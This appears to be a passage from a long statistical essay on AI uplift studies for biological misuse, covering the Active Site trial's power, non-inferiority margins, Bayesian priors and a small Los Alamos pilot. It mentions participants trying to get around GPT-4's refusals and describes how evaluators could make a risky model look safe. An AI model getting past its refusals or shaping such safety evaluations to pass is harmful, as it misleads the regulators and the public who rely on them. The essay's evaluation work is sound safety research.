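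Low success rates reduce power because they shrink the difference between the arms faster than they shrink the standard error. The power calculation assumed that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.15. From a base rate of 18.8%, that is an increase of 21.6 percentage points, about three times the standard error of 7.2 points. From a base rate of 6.6%, the increase is only 7.6 points, while the standard error falls only to 4.9. The expected difference is then about 1.5 standard errors, which is below the significance threshold. The chance of detecting it falls from 90% to about 35%, and restoring it to 90% would take roughly 300 people per arm.

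Because so few participants succeeded, Hong and colleagues also replaced their preregistered z-test for two proportions with Fisher's exact test. The z-test relies on the bell-curve approximation. In a trial of this size, it would give a significant result for uplift if three people succeeded in the AI arm and none in the control arm, even though chance alone would put all three in the AI arm 12.5% of the time.

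The researchers changed the test after the data were in, which is usually a warning sign because researchers can try several tests and keep the one they like. But they registered the new analysis plan before they learned who had been in which arm. Although they could see that few people had succeeded overall, they couldn't tell which test would favour the AI. Before learning the assignments, they also lowered the pass mark for producing the virus, because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. The new test was also stricter: with five successes in the control arm, it needed thirteen in the AI arm, while the original z-test would have needed twelve.

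After the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated its power using the control arm's observed success rate. They report about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and about a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Recalculating with Fisher's exact test gives noticeably lower figures.

| Odds ratio | Success rate with AI (6.6% without) | Reported power | Power with the z-test | Power with Fisher's exact test |
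|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3% | 36% | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 73% | 69% | 59% |

The reported figures are close to those for the z-test, so they may have been calculated with that test, which the researchers had abandoned. With the test they used instead, the trial would have missed a near-doubling of the success rate three times out of four. About two times in five, it would also have missed a rise to 17.4%, which is more than two and a half times the control arm's rate.

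### What the trial ruled out anyway

The main objection to relying on superiority tests is that failing to find uplift is different from finding that there is none. If regulators or developers treat "no significant difference" as "safe", they will approve some models only because the studies were too small to detect uplift. This objection applies to the Active Site trial because it had so little power to detect a doubling.

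Defenders of the test can reply that a registered null result comes with an interval, which may exclude effects that people seriously expected. The 95% interval for the difference between the arms runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. It excludes the 21.6 points assumed in the power calculation, the 15 points between the median forecasts and, narrowly, the superforecasters' 8 points. Active Site concludes only that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

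That conclusion is sound for the difference in percentage points, but the interval for the ratio is less reassuring. Its upper end of 2.62 is above both the ratio of 2.15 that the trial was designed to detect and the 2.25 implied by the median forecasts. The data therefore exclude a large increase in the number of successful novices, but they are compatible with AI doubling a small number. For novices with eight weeks in a laboratory, a doubling would mean six or seven more successes per hundred people. If the doubling also held for people with more skill or more time, half of whom might otherwise fail, it would add far more successes. The researchers' later Bayesian analysis, which pools all the tasks, is also compatible with a doubling.

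The trial also gave evidence about how capable novices are without AI, which had been seriously disputed. The median virologist expected 30% of the control arm to finish, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. The observed rate was 6.6%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%, so the virologists' figure was clearly too high. Righetti considers this baseline one of the trial's two main contributions because it will help people interpret any larger effect in a future trial. The other is that the result surprised most of the forecasters and led several to lower their risk estimates.

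The revisions were small, however. Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's result and asked again how likely a human-caused disease outbreak was in 2028, counting only outbreaks with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, although by then they had also seen one another's forecasts. Small revisions seem reasonable, because the trial tested one kind of attacker with the models of mid-2025, and Righetti warns that such trials may understate what people could do with more practice. For instance, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded a picture of their experiment for a model to examine.

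The survey also helps show when a superiority test would be enough. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it. If those were the true rates, a repeat of the Active Site trial with the same number of people would detect the difference about 95% of the time. But the forecasters expected success with AI to reach only 11% by 2030, and the repeat would detect that rise over the same control rate of 6.6% about one time in six. Superiority tests can give a clear positive answer when AI makes a big difference, as it did for the novices in Zhang's study of computer-based biology problems.

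The rule works less well when the people running a study would prefer to find no effect. Because it treats AI as harmless until a test shows otherwise, a developer who wants a reassuring result can get one by recruiting fewer people. Preregistration doesn't prevent this, since a developer can honestly register a tiny study. Suppose a study had 25 people and one success in each arm. Its researchers would report "no significant difference", as Hong and colleagues did, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from -16 to +16 percentage points. They could not rule out that AI had raised the success rate from 4% to 20%.

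## The view that a study must show uplift is below a limit

A second view is that a developer who cites a study as evidence that a model is safe should bear the burden of proof. Researchers first set a margin, the largest uplift they would tolerate. The null hypothesis is that the AI gives at least that much uplift, and the developer may call the model safe only if the data reject it. A study that detects no uplift because it is small can't reject this hypothesis.

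Suppose a model raises success on a task from 6.6%, the rate in the Active Site trial's control arm, to 16.6%, and the limit on acceptable uplift is 10 percentage points. A study with 25 people per arm that tests for superiority would find no significant difference about 84% of the time. If the same study had to show that uplift was below 10 points, it would clear the model only about 5% of the time. But it would also clear a model with no effect only about 37% of the time, so developers who want to clear a safe model have a reason to recruit more people.

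### How the test works

Drug regulators faced this problem decades ago with generic medicines. A company has to show that its generic delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original does. Under an older practice, a generic passed if the study found no significant difference and had 80% power to detect a 20% difference. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed in a 1987 paper that a generic could fail under this rule because of a trivial difference in a precise study, while one with a larger difference could pass in a noisier study. He recommended two one-sided tests instead.

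The procedure needs an upper and a lower margin, such as +10 and −10 points. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is +10 or more in one test, and −10 or less in the other. Researchers declare equivalence only if they reject both at the 5% level, so the larger of the two p-values determines the result. They don't need to correct for running two tests, because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

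A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer, because two one-sided tests at 5% both reject exactly when the whole interval lies between the margins. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The FDA applies this rule to generic drugs, usually requiring the 90% interval for the ratio of average blood levels to lie between 80% and 125%. Lakens has promoted the procedure among psychologists, and Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to use it whenever they find no significant difference.

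For misuse, only the upper margin matters. Success in these studies means that participants got further with a dangerous task, so a large positive difference is the harm. If the AI made people worse at the task, that would not be a reason to withhold it. Researchers can therefore drop the lower test, which leaves a non-inferiority test. In medicine, this test is used to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an old one. In an uplift study, it is used to show that giving people AI is not unacceptably worse for safety than leaving them without it. The AI passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin.

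Dropping the lower test also reduces the number of participants needed. With a 50% baseline, a 10-point margin and no true effect, an equivalence test needs about 428 people per arm for 80% power, compared with about 309 for a non-inferiority test.

A study can pass a non-inferiority test and still find significant uplift. Suppose 9% of 2,000 people succeed with AI and 6.6% of 2,000 succeed without it. The difference of 2.4 points is significant, but the upper end of the 90% interval is 3.8 points, so the data also show that uplift is below a margin of 5 points. Most small studies show neither that the AI helps nor that any uplift is below the margin. In its 1998 guideline *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards, calls it inappropriate to treat such a result as proof of equivalence.

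### How many people it takes to rule out uplift

The sample size follows from the same reasoning as the minimum detectable effect. If the AI truly has no effect and a proportion p of people succeed in both arms, the margin must be 2.49 standard errors above zero for an 80% chance of passing. Solving for the sample size gives

people per arm = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p) / margin².

The table applies this formula to margins in percentage points, and uses a similar approximation for ratios.

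| Uplift to rule out | Success rate without AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6.6% | 76 |
| 5 points | 6.6% | 305 |
| 10 points | 50% | 309 |
| 5 points | 50% | 1,237 |
| Doubling | 6.6% | about 370 |
| Doubling | 1% | about 2,600 |

The approximation slightly overstates power when few people succeed. With 76 people per arm, a calculation over every possible pair of success counts, using Hong and colleagues' interval method for differences, gives about 76% power instead of 80%.

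The figures also assume that the AI gives no help, which is unlikely for a capable model. The required sample size depends on the distance between the true uplift and the margin. With a 6.6% baseline and a margin of 10 points, a true uplift of 3 points raises the requirement from 76 people per arm to about 187, and a true uplift of 5 points raises it to about 406. Researchers who plan for zero uplift will often get an inconclusive result for a model whose uplift is well below the margin.

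As the task gets harder, it becomes easier to show that uplift is below a limit set in percentage points, but harder to show that it is below a limit set as a ratio. If almost nobody can do the task, even a modest study can rule out a rise of 10 points, because nearly everyone fails with or without AI. This is a weakness of the rule, because developers could be tempted to set too hard a task instead of recruiting too few people.

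### The Active Site result under different margins

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to test for superiority, so any margin applied to it now is chosen after the fact. The trial is still a useful example because it happened to have about enough people to rule out a 10-point rise at the observed baseline.

The published 95% intervals have upper limits of a 6.9 percentage point rise and a 2.62-fold increase. These limits correspond to a one-sided test at 2.5%, the level regulators usually ask for in non-inferiority trials. The recalculated limits for a one-sided test at 5% are 5.4 points and a 2.2-fold increase.

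| Margin | Upper limit, one-sided 5% | Does the result rule out uplift this large? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5.4 points | No |
| 10 points | 5.4 points | Yes |
| Doubling | 2.2-fold | No |
| Threefold | 2.2-fold | Yes |
| Fivefold | 2.2-fold | Yes |

The verdicts are the same at the stricter level. Someone who would tolerate up to 10 more successes per hundred novices could therefore call the mid-2025 models acceptable for this task, but someone who would not tolerate a doubling could not.

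The two limits are consistent because the control rate of 6.6% is only an estimate. A 2.6-fold increase from 6.6% would be a rise of more than 10 points, which the data exclude. But the true control rate could easily be 3.2%, and a 2.6-fold increase would then bring it to 8.4%, a rise of about 5 points. The trial was too small to measure the control rate precisely, and a ratio is very sensitive to that rate when it is near zero.

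The verdict also depends on which outcome is tested. For the five individual tasks, the upper ends of the 95% intervals were 16.9 points for pipetting, 28.1 for growing cells, 9.2 for assembling DNA, 17.8 for producing the virus and 13.4 for measuring RNA. With a margin of 10 points, the AI would pass on DNA assembly and fail on the other four. The primary outcome passes partly because it required success on three tasks in a row, which few people managed in either arm. Researchers have to fix both the outcome and the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise a developer could pick an outcome that gives the verdict they want.

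### Choosing the margin

Choosing the limit is harder than doing the mathematics. In medicine, the FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials gives a method for choosing this limit, called the margin. Researchers estimate from past trials how much better the old drug is than a placebo, then judge how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose. The trial must show that the new drug falls short of the old one by less than that amount. Uplift studies have no such past trials, and their limit applies to added danger rather than lost benefit.

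OpenAI faced this problem in its 2024 study. It wrote that it was not yet clear what level of increased access to information would be dangerous, and that the level probably changes as laboratory services become easier to obtain. It used a provisional threshold of 8 out of 10 for accuracy and counted how many participants reached it on each task. In principle, only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the step, but very few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks. A threshold like this defines which individual results are worrying. Setting a margin would also require deciding how many more people could reach the threshold with AI before the increase became unacceptable.

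Anthropic's safety policy described its threshold in words. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg, describes the threshold as concerning models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* uses the phrase "substantially increase". Neither phrase can serve as a margin until somebody attaches a number to it.

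Some researchers have suggested numbers, at least as illustrations. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a fivefold increase, which would be a ratio margin. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, describes an invented developer that raises its risk rating if three of five warning signs appear. One sign is a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. This isn't a proposed limit, and it would be a lax one, since the AI could raise success from 50% to 75% without reaching it. With a 50% baseline, about 34 people per arm would be enough to rule out a 30-point rise.

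The margin could instead be based on expected harm. Suppose experts think that 20 groups will seriously attempt some attack over a decade, and that the AI would change their chances of success as much as it changes the participants' chances. An uplift of 10 points would then mean two more successful attacks over the decade, and an uplift of 1 point would mean one more every five decades. If that is still too many, the margin must be below 1 point. But ruling out a rise of 1 point from a 6.6% baseline takes about 7,600 people per arm, which would make the whole study about a hundred times the size of the Active Site trial. For the worst attacks, no feasible study could rule out uplift above a margin chosen this way. The study would have to be part of a larger argument that also covers how many people are likely to try and what else would stop them.

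This calculation is a reason to set the margin in percentage points, because the number of additional attacks depends on the difference in success rates. But that difference comes from the study, and real attackers may have a different baseline from the participants. A ratio margin gives some protection when the study's task was so hard that few people could succeed. A cautious plan could set both margins and require the AI to pass both.

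Researchers also have to choose what to compare the AI with. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing new models only with existing ones, because the total risk could grow quickly over many releases. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 5 percentage points to its predecessor's success rate. Starting from 6.6%, six releases could raise the rate to 36.6%, even though every model passed. Drug researchers use the term "biocreep" for the same problem, where each new drug is slightly worse than the one before. Researchers running uplift studies can avoid it by always comparing each model's users with people who have no AI, although that gets harder as search engines and websites fill with AI-generated answers.

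### Objections to the rule

Setting a margin takes judgement, as it did for the 20% limit for generic drugs, so critics can object that any margin is arbitrary. Testing for superiority doesn't avoid this judgement, because the sample size then determines which effects go unnoticed. An explicit margin at least lets outsiders dispute the number before the study begins.

Researchers can also report their results without choosing a margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. It therefore reported the smallest margin at which both one-sided tests would reject. For the Active Site trial's primary outcome, the corresponding one-sided limits are the 5.4 points and the 2.2-fold increase. Readers can compare these with whatever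 limit they prefer. A developer still needs a margin to decide on a release, but it shouldn't adopt the smallest one its own study passed.

Lakens and his colleagues have also suggested that researchers who can't otherwise justify a margin could base it on the effects they have the resources to study. This is reasonable for psychologists who want to be open about what a study can detect. In a safety test it would defeat the purpose of the rule, because a developer that ran a smaller study would get a looser limit.

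Cost is a more serious objection. At the Active Site trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, the 610 people needed to rule out a rise of 5 points would cost about $7.6 million, or somewhat less because much of the cost is fixed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, and that trial was far smaller. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. With nine people per arm and no true effect, a study has 80% power to rule out only rises of about 1.2 standard deviations or more in the average score.

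The rule doesn't require a large study, because a developer that can't show that uplift is tolerable can add safeguards instead. Anthropic called its added safeguards for Claude Opus 4 precautionary, explaining that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific background. The company didn't run a formal non-inferiority test, but it did place the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe.

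*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) offers another way to limit the burden of evaluation. It recommends weighing that burden against the information the evaluation would provide, taking account of the developer's size, its release plans, and whether it created its own constraints. It also favours evaluating in tiers, so a developer might clear weak models with cheap tests and run large human trials only on the rest. Under this approach, a rushed release date would be a weak excuse because the developer chose it.

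The objection that statisticians take most seriously is that careless trials can make a harmful AI look safe. Random noise widens the confidence interval and makes the test harder to pass, but some mistakes dilute the effect and make the test easier to pass. If 20% of the control arm secretly uses AI and 30% of the AI arm ignores it, the observed uplift will be about half the true uplift. In a trial with 309 people per arm, a 50% baseline and a margin of 10 points, an AI that gives exactly 10 points of uplift should pass only 5% of the time. With this much dilution, it would pass about a third of the time. Recruiting more people would raise that rate further, because the trial would measure the diluted effect more precisely.

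Dilution also occurs in practice. OpenAI found that a small share of participants given GPT-4 never used it, and that students spent time trying to get around its refusals. OpenAI accepted this as realistic because real attackers may also neglect a useful tool. In the Active Site trial, use of the models over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per person. Four people in the control arm admitted to using AI, and another seven have no recorded answer.

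Superiority tests have the same weakness, because a diluted effect is also less likely to be significant. Reversing the burden of proof removes the advantage of running a small study but not the advantage of a diluted effect, so regulators add other checks. The ICH guideline notes that counting everyone in the arm they were assigned to is cautious in a superiority trial but generally not in a non-inferiority trial. Researchers should therefore also analyse only the people who followed the plan. In the Active Site trial, doing so raises the upper ends of the 95% intervals from 6.9 to 8.2 points and from 2.62-fold to 2.64-fold. The AI still passes a margin of 10 points, but the results still do not rule out a doubling.

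Drug regulators also ask whether a trial could have distinguished an effective treatment from an ineffective one, a property they call assay sensitivity. An uplift study could test this by adding a third arm that gets help known to work, such as a human tutor. If the tutored participants did no better than the control arm, the task was too hard or the trial too careless for a finding of no uplift from the AI to be reassuring. The third arm would add to the study's cost, but it would help reveal whether a developer had set an impossible task.

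Outsiders can look for such problems before the data are collected. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes host a secure registry, where independent reviewers would examine a study's methods in advance without making sensitive details public. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to assist cyberattacks. Under this template, a human uplift result is adequate only if the study meets conditions such as having a representative sample. A study of unmotivated volunteers who barely used the model would not meet them, even if its interval lay far below the margin.

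## The view that uplift should be estimated with Bayesian models

Superiority and non-inferiority tests both produce a verdict, which is often unhelpful when the study is small. A third view is that researchers should report how probable each size of uplift is and let decision-makers judge whether the risk is acceptable. A developer deciding whether to add filters has to weigh the chance of a large uplift against the harm of blocking legitimate questions. A result of "no significant difference" or "not shown to be below 5 points" doesn't give that chance. If a study instead reported a 7% chance that the AI at least doubles success, a developer and a regulator could both use that estimate, even if the developer accepted the risk and the regulator didn't.

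Drug regulators have become more open to this approach. The FDA's draft guideline *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) covers trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. In announcing it, the FDA wrote that Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to recruit. Uplift studies also have few people to recruit.

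### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek write in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* that a Bayesian analysis needs a model of how the observed results could have come about and a prior. The prior represents information from outside the study by assigning a probability to each possible effect before the data come in.

The data then change these probabilities through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed result under each possible value. In the Active Site trial, 5 of the 76 people in the control arm completed all three core tasks. The probability of exactly five successes is 15% if the true success rate is 5%, but 1.4% if the true rate is 15%. The data therefore favour a rate of 5% over 15% by a factor of 11. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives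 the posterior.

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, and its upper end is a credible upper bound. Unlike a confidence interval, it means there is a 95% probability that the effect lies inside, provided the model and the prior are right.

For success rates, the calculation is simple if the prior is a beta distribution, one of a family of curves between 0 and 1 described by two numbers, a and b. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) states that if the prior is Beta(a, b) and y of n people succeed, the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y). In the prior, a and b work like counts of imaginary successes and failures, and the average is a/(a + b).

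Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The control arm had five successes and 71 failures, so its posterior is Beta(6, 72), with an average of 7.7%. The AI arm had four successes and 73 failures, so its posterior is Beta(5, 74), with an average of 6.3%. Comparing the two posteriors gives a probability of about 36% that the AI raised the success rate. The probability that it raised the rate by a factor of at least 1.5 is about 15%, falling to 7% for a factor of at least 2 and under 2% for a factor of at least 3.

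The 95% credible interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to about 2.7, almost the same as the confidence interval that Hong and colleagues published. The two intervals are often this close when the prior is weak, but only the credible interval can be read as a 95% probability that the risk ratio lies in that range.

### What a sceptic and an alarmed expert would conclude

A uniform prior is a poor description of what anyone believed, since nobody expected novices to be as likely to succeed 90% of the time as 10%. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* describes how to build a sceptical prior, which gives only a small probability, such as 5%, to an effect as large as the researchers hoped to find. For the Active Site trial, a Beta(8, 92) prior in both arms comes close to meeting this standard. Its mean is 8%, the superforecasters' median forecast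 for the control arm, and it gives about a 6% chance to an increase as large as the 2.15-fold one the trial was designed to detect.

An alarmed prior can be based on the median forecasts of all the experts and superforecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed, which were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Beta(3, 22) for the control arm and Beta(7, 18) for the AI arm have means of 12% and 28%. These priors carry as much weight as 25 imaginary participants per arm, compared with 100 for the sceptical prior.

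| Prior | Chance that AI helps (before → after the data) | Chance that AI at least doubles success (before → after) | 95% credible interval for the risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% → 36% | 25% → 7% | 0.24 to 2.7 |
| Sceptical | 50% → 41% | 8% → 2% | 0.42 to 2.0 |
| Alarmed | 93% → 76% | 63% → 21% | 0.58 to 3.5 |

The sceptical prior leaves a higher probability that the AI helped than the uniform prior does, because it gives low probability to large effects in either direction, including harmful ones.

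The main objection to Bayesian analysis is that the prior is subjective. In the table, the chance that AI helps ranges from 36% to 76% depending on the prior, and the chance of a doubling ranges from 2% to 21%. In a large trial, changing the prior hardly changes the answer. *Is convalescent plasma futile in COVID-19?* applied four priors to a trial of 11,558 patients, and the probability of any benefit stayed between 62% and 65%. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* argues that a completed trial should have enough data to convince optimists and pessimists alike, but nine successes among 153 people are too few to do that.

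The usual reply is to publish the results under several priors, as the table does, so that readers can see how far the conclusion depends on the data. This is better than reporting a single probability, but a developer can still emphasise the sceptical row. A sceptical prior is the cautious choice in medicine because it guards against approving a useless drug, but in a safety study it makes the AI look less dangerous, so the alarmed prior is the cautious choice.

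Expert forecasts offer a partial solution. Parry and colleagues collected theirs before anyone knew the results, so nobody could adjust the prior to get a preferred answer. Righetti, in an essay for METR, calls such registered predictions a very useful reference point. But the forecasts can also be wrong. According to a summary by Becaris Publishing, the FDA's draft asks companies to check for "prior-data conflict", where the results are hard to reconcile with the prior. The alarmed prior fails this check badly. Under that prior, the expected number of successes in the AI arm was about 22, and the chance of four or fewer was only about one in 300. Combining it with the data averages two sources that disagree, so the 21% chance of a doubling deserves less weight than the other two figures.

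Researchers can also work backwards from the conclusion. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* covers techniques for calculating how sceptical someone would have to be to reject a finding. The same approach can be used to test alarm about uplift. To still think a doubling was as likely as not after seeing the Active Site data, someone would have to hold the 12% and 28% forecasts as firmly as if they had already observed about 150 people per arm, twice as many as took part. Readers can then judge whether such confidence was justified.

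### How Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks

The beta calculation uses only the nine people who completed the core tasks. Participants also had many successes on individual tasks, which the primary outcome does not count.

| Task | Successes in AI arm (of 77) | Successes in control arm (of 76) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
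| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |

After the main analysis, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all 279 task successes, together with the failures. In outline, it has the form

log-odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the participant + effect of AI on that task,

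where the last term applies only to the AI arm. The participant's skill is a random effect, meaning that the model treats the 153 skill levels as draws from one bell curve and estimates the curve's width. This matters because someone who is good at one laboratory task is probably good at others, so five results from one person are not five independent pieces of evidence.

The model treats the effects of AI on the five tasks as draws from a bell curve with average β and standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, AI has the same effect on every task, and all the data can go into one estimate. If τ is very large, results on one task don't help estimate the effect on another. Training material from NIBR, the research arm of the drug company Novartis, describes these two extremes for combining trials. Partial pooling falls between them. It moves each task's estimate towards the average, and moves the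 noisiest estimates furthest.

Hong and colleagues chose weakly informative priors, which rule out absurd values but otherwise have little influence on the estimates. The posterior has no simple formula like the beta rule, so they drew thousands of samples from it by computer. They used the samples to simulate successes and failures in each arm, then calculated risk ratios from the simulations.

They compared four models, with or without a term for individual skill and with or without partial pooling across tasks. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model fitted to the rest of the data would predict each result left out. The models with individual skill scored −309.0 with partial pooling and −310.8 without it, while the models without individual skill scored −362.7 and −364.9 (higher is better). Cross-validation therefore gives good reason to include individual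 skill but almost no reason to prefer partial pooling.

For completing all three core tasks, the chosen model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that AI helps. Hong and colleagues also used the model to predict the effect on a new task of the same general kind, attempted by new participants. The predicted risk ratio is 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of a positive effect.

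### Why the estimate rose from 0.79 to 1.32

The same trial now seems to show that AI probably helps, although fewer people with AI finished than people without it. The change comes from using different data, not from the prior, since Hong and colleagues chose a weak one.

The ratio of 0.79 compares only four finishers with five. The model estimates the chance of finishing from the results on separate tasks, and the AI arm did better on two of the three core tasks. Multiplying the three core ratios gives 1.62, but this assumes that success on one task is unrelated to success on the others. Under that assumption, only two or three people in the whole trial would have been expected to finish. Nine did, because the same people tended to succeed repeatedly, which the model's skill term allows for.

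Partial pooling also raises the estimate for assembling DNA, the core task on which the AI arm did worse. On its own data, DNA assembly has an odds ratio of 0.82, which suggests that AI was a slight hindrance. In a simplified version of the model that ignores individual skill, the pooled odds ratio is 1.17 if τ is 0.3, meaning that AI's effects are similar across tasks, which suggests that AI helped. If τ is 0.8, meaning that the effects vary more, the pooled odds ratio is 0.92, which still suggests a slight hindrance.

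Borrowing between tasks is sound only if there is no known reason to expect AI to help more with some than with others. Berry Consultants, a firm that designs Bayesian trials, says the benefit of borrowing from earlier trials likewise depends on how similar the trials are. That condition may not hold for the tasks in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling DNA. If AI is bad at one step for a specific reason, its success at other steps is weak evidence that it helps with that one.

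Another problem is that participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. In the AI arm, 53 people grew cells, against 42 in the control arm. Of those, 26% in the AI arm and 21% in the control arm produced the virus, a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.54. Part of the AI arm's advantage at virus production therefore comes from its advantage at cell culture. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the model has no term for this dependence, so it may count some of the benefit twice when it simulates the whole sequence. They acknowledge that prerequisites, timing and participants' choice of tasks make it impossible to isolate AI's effect on each task.

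The other statistical models that Hong and colleagues tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates and differed more on individual tasks, so the rise probably came more from using the separate tasks in place of the nine finishers than from partial pooling. The 279 successes are better evidence than the nine finishers on the broad question of whether mid-2025 AI models gave novices any help in the laboratory. The figure of 1.32 is a reasonable estimate for the chance of completing the whole sequence if AI affects the sequence only through the separate tasks. The trial had too few finishers to test that assumption.

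### Two intervals that end at 2.62

The Active Site trial produced two easily confused intervals that, by coincidence, share an upper end of 2.62. The confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is for completing all three core tasks and is based on the four and five finishers. The credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is for success on one new task and comes from the Bayesian model.

The distinction matters because gains on separate tasks can multiply. If AI raised success 1.42-fold on each of three unrelated tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise about 2.9-fold. A bound of 2.62 for one task therefore doesn't limit the uplift for a longer sequence to 2.62. The Bayesian interval for the core sequence ends at 2.35, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* rounds to 2.4 in its best estimate for the average novice.

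Commentators have mixed up other results as well. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but the figure is an estimate of success on a whole task. Hong and colleagues used a separate model to analyse progress through the steps.

### Choices made after the data, and bounds read as guarantees

Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, and they label it as post-hoc. It could therefore have been chosen to give a favoured answer, and the choice had a large effect. The chance that AI helps with the core sequence is 36% under the uniform-prior calculation and 78% under the hierarchical model, a gap as wide as the one between the uniform and alarmed priors. Hong and colleagues published their code and the results of all four models, so outsiders can check for selective reporting among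 those four, but not among models that nobody tried.

Registering the analysis in advance is a better safeguard, and even an unplanned reanalysis can get some of this protection. *Effect of intraoperative PEEP with recruitment maneuvers*, a protocol for reanalysing three finished trials of ventilation during surgery, set a sceptical, an optimistic and a pessimistic prior before the new analysis began. The protection is weaker when the original results are already known. A repeat of the Active Site trial could do better by registering the hierarchical model, its priors and the rule for choosing between models before recruiting anyone.

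Even with registration, the model would have to estimate τ, the variation in AI's effect between tasks, from only five tasks. A rough calculation from the counts, again ignoring individual skill, shows that the data are compatible with any τ from zero to about 0.8. At 0.8, the odds ratio for a typical task would differ from the average by a factor of more than two. The prior on τ therefore strongly influences the interval for a new task, and recruiting more people without adding tasks wouldn't reduce that influence much. Hong and colleagues could test this influence by refitting the model with wider and narrower priors on τ.

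The true effect can exceed even a well-estimated credible bound. Hong and colleagues describe their bound as "excluding effects over 2.6X" for average uplift on a task, but their model still assigns about a 2.5% probability to larger effects. That probability assumes that the model is correct and that new users, tasks and AI systems resemble those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because people are getting better at using LLMs and newer biology tools make fewer errors. Righetti adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

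The interval includes none of this uncertainty, but researchers could add it. If experts thought the risk ratio for practised attackers would be 1.5 times that for the trial's novices, the upper bound for a new task would rise from 2.62 to 3.9. The multiplier would be a judgement, like a prior, and researchers could register it and vary it in the same way.

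## The view that small studies should observe rather than test

A count of successes leaves out most of what happens in a small study. A participant may spend three days in a laboratory with a chatbot, follow some of its answers and lose an afternoon to a bad one, yet count only as a pass or a fail in the data. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat those details as a main result. They think uplift studies should explain how AI changes what people do, and that designing them around statistical significance makes little sense.

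### Ten people at Los Alamos

They reached this view by running a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They recruited ten employees with no laboratory biology experience and randomly assigned five to each arm. The control arm could use anything on the internet except AI. The AI arm could also use ChatGPT o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI supplied the access, and the researchers encouraged the arm's members to use the "deep research" mode.

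The task was a common three-day procedure for getting bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and then make a harmless protein. Participants worked separately while staff watched, both for safety and to see where people got stuck. An expert assisted anyone who could not continue, for example by helping them word another question to the chatbot without giving away the next step. Each participant could make two attempts.

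| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

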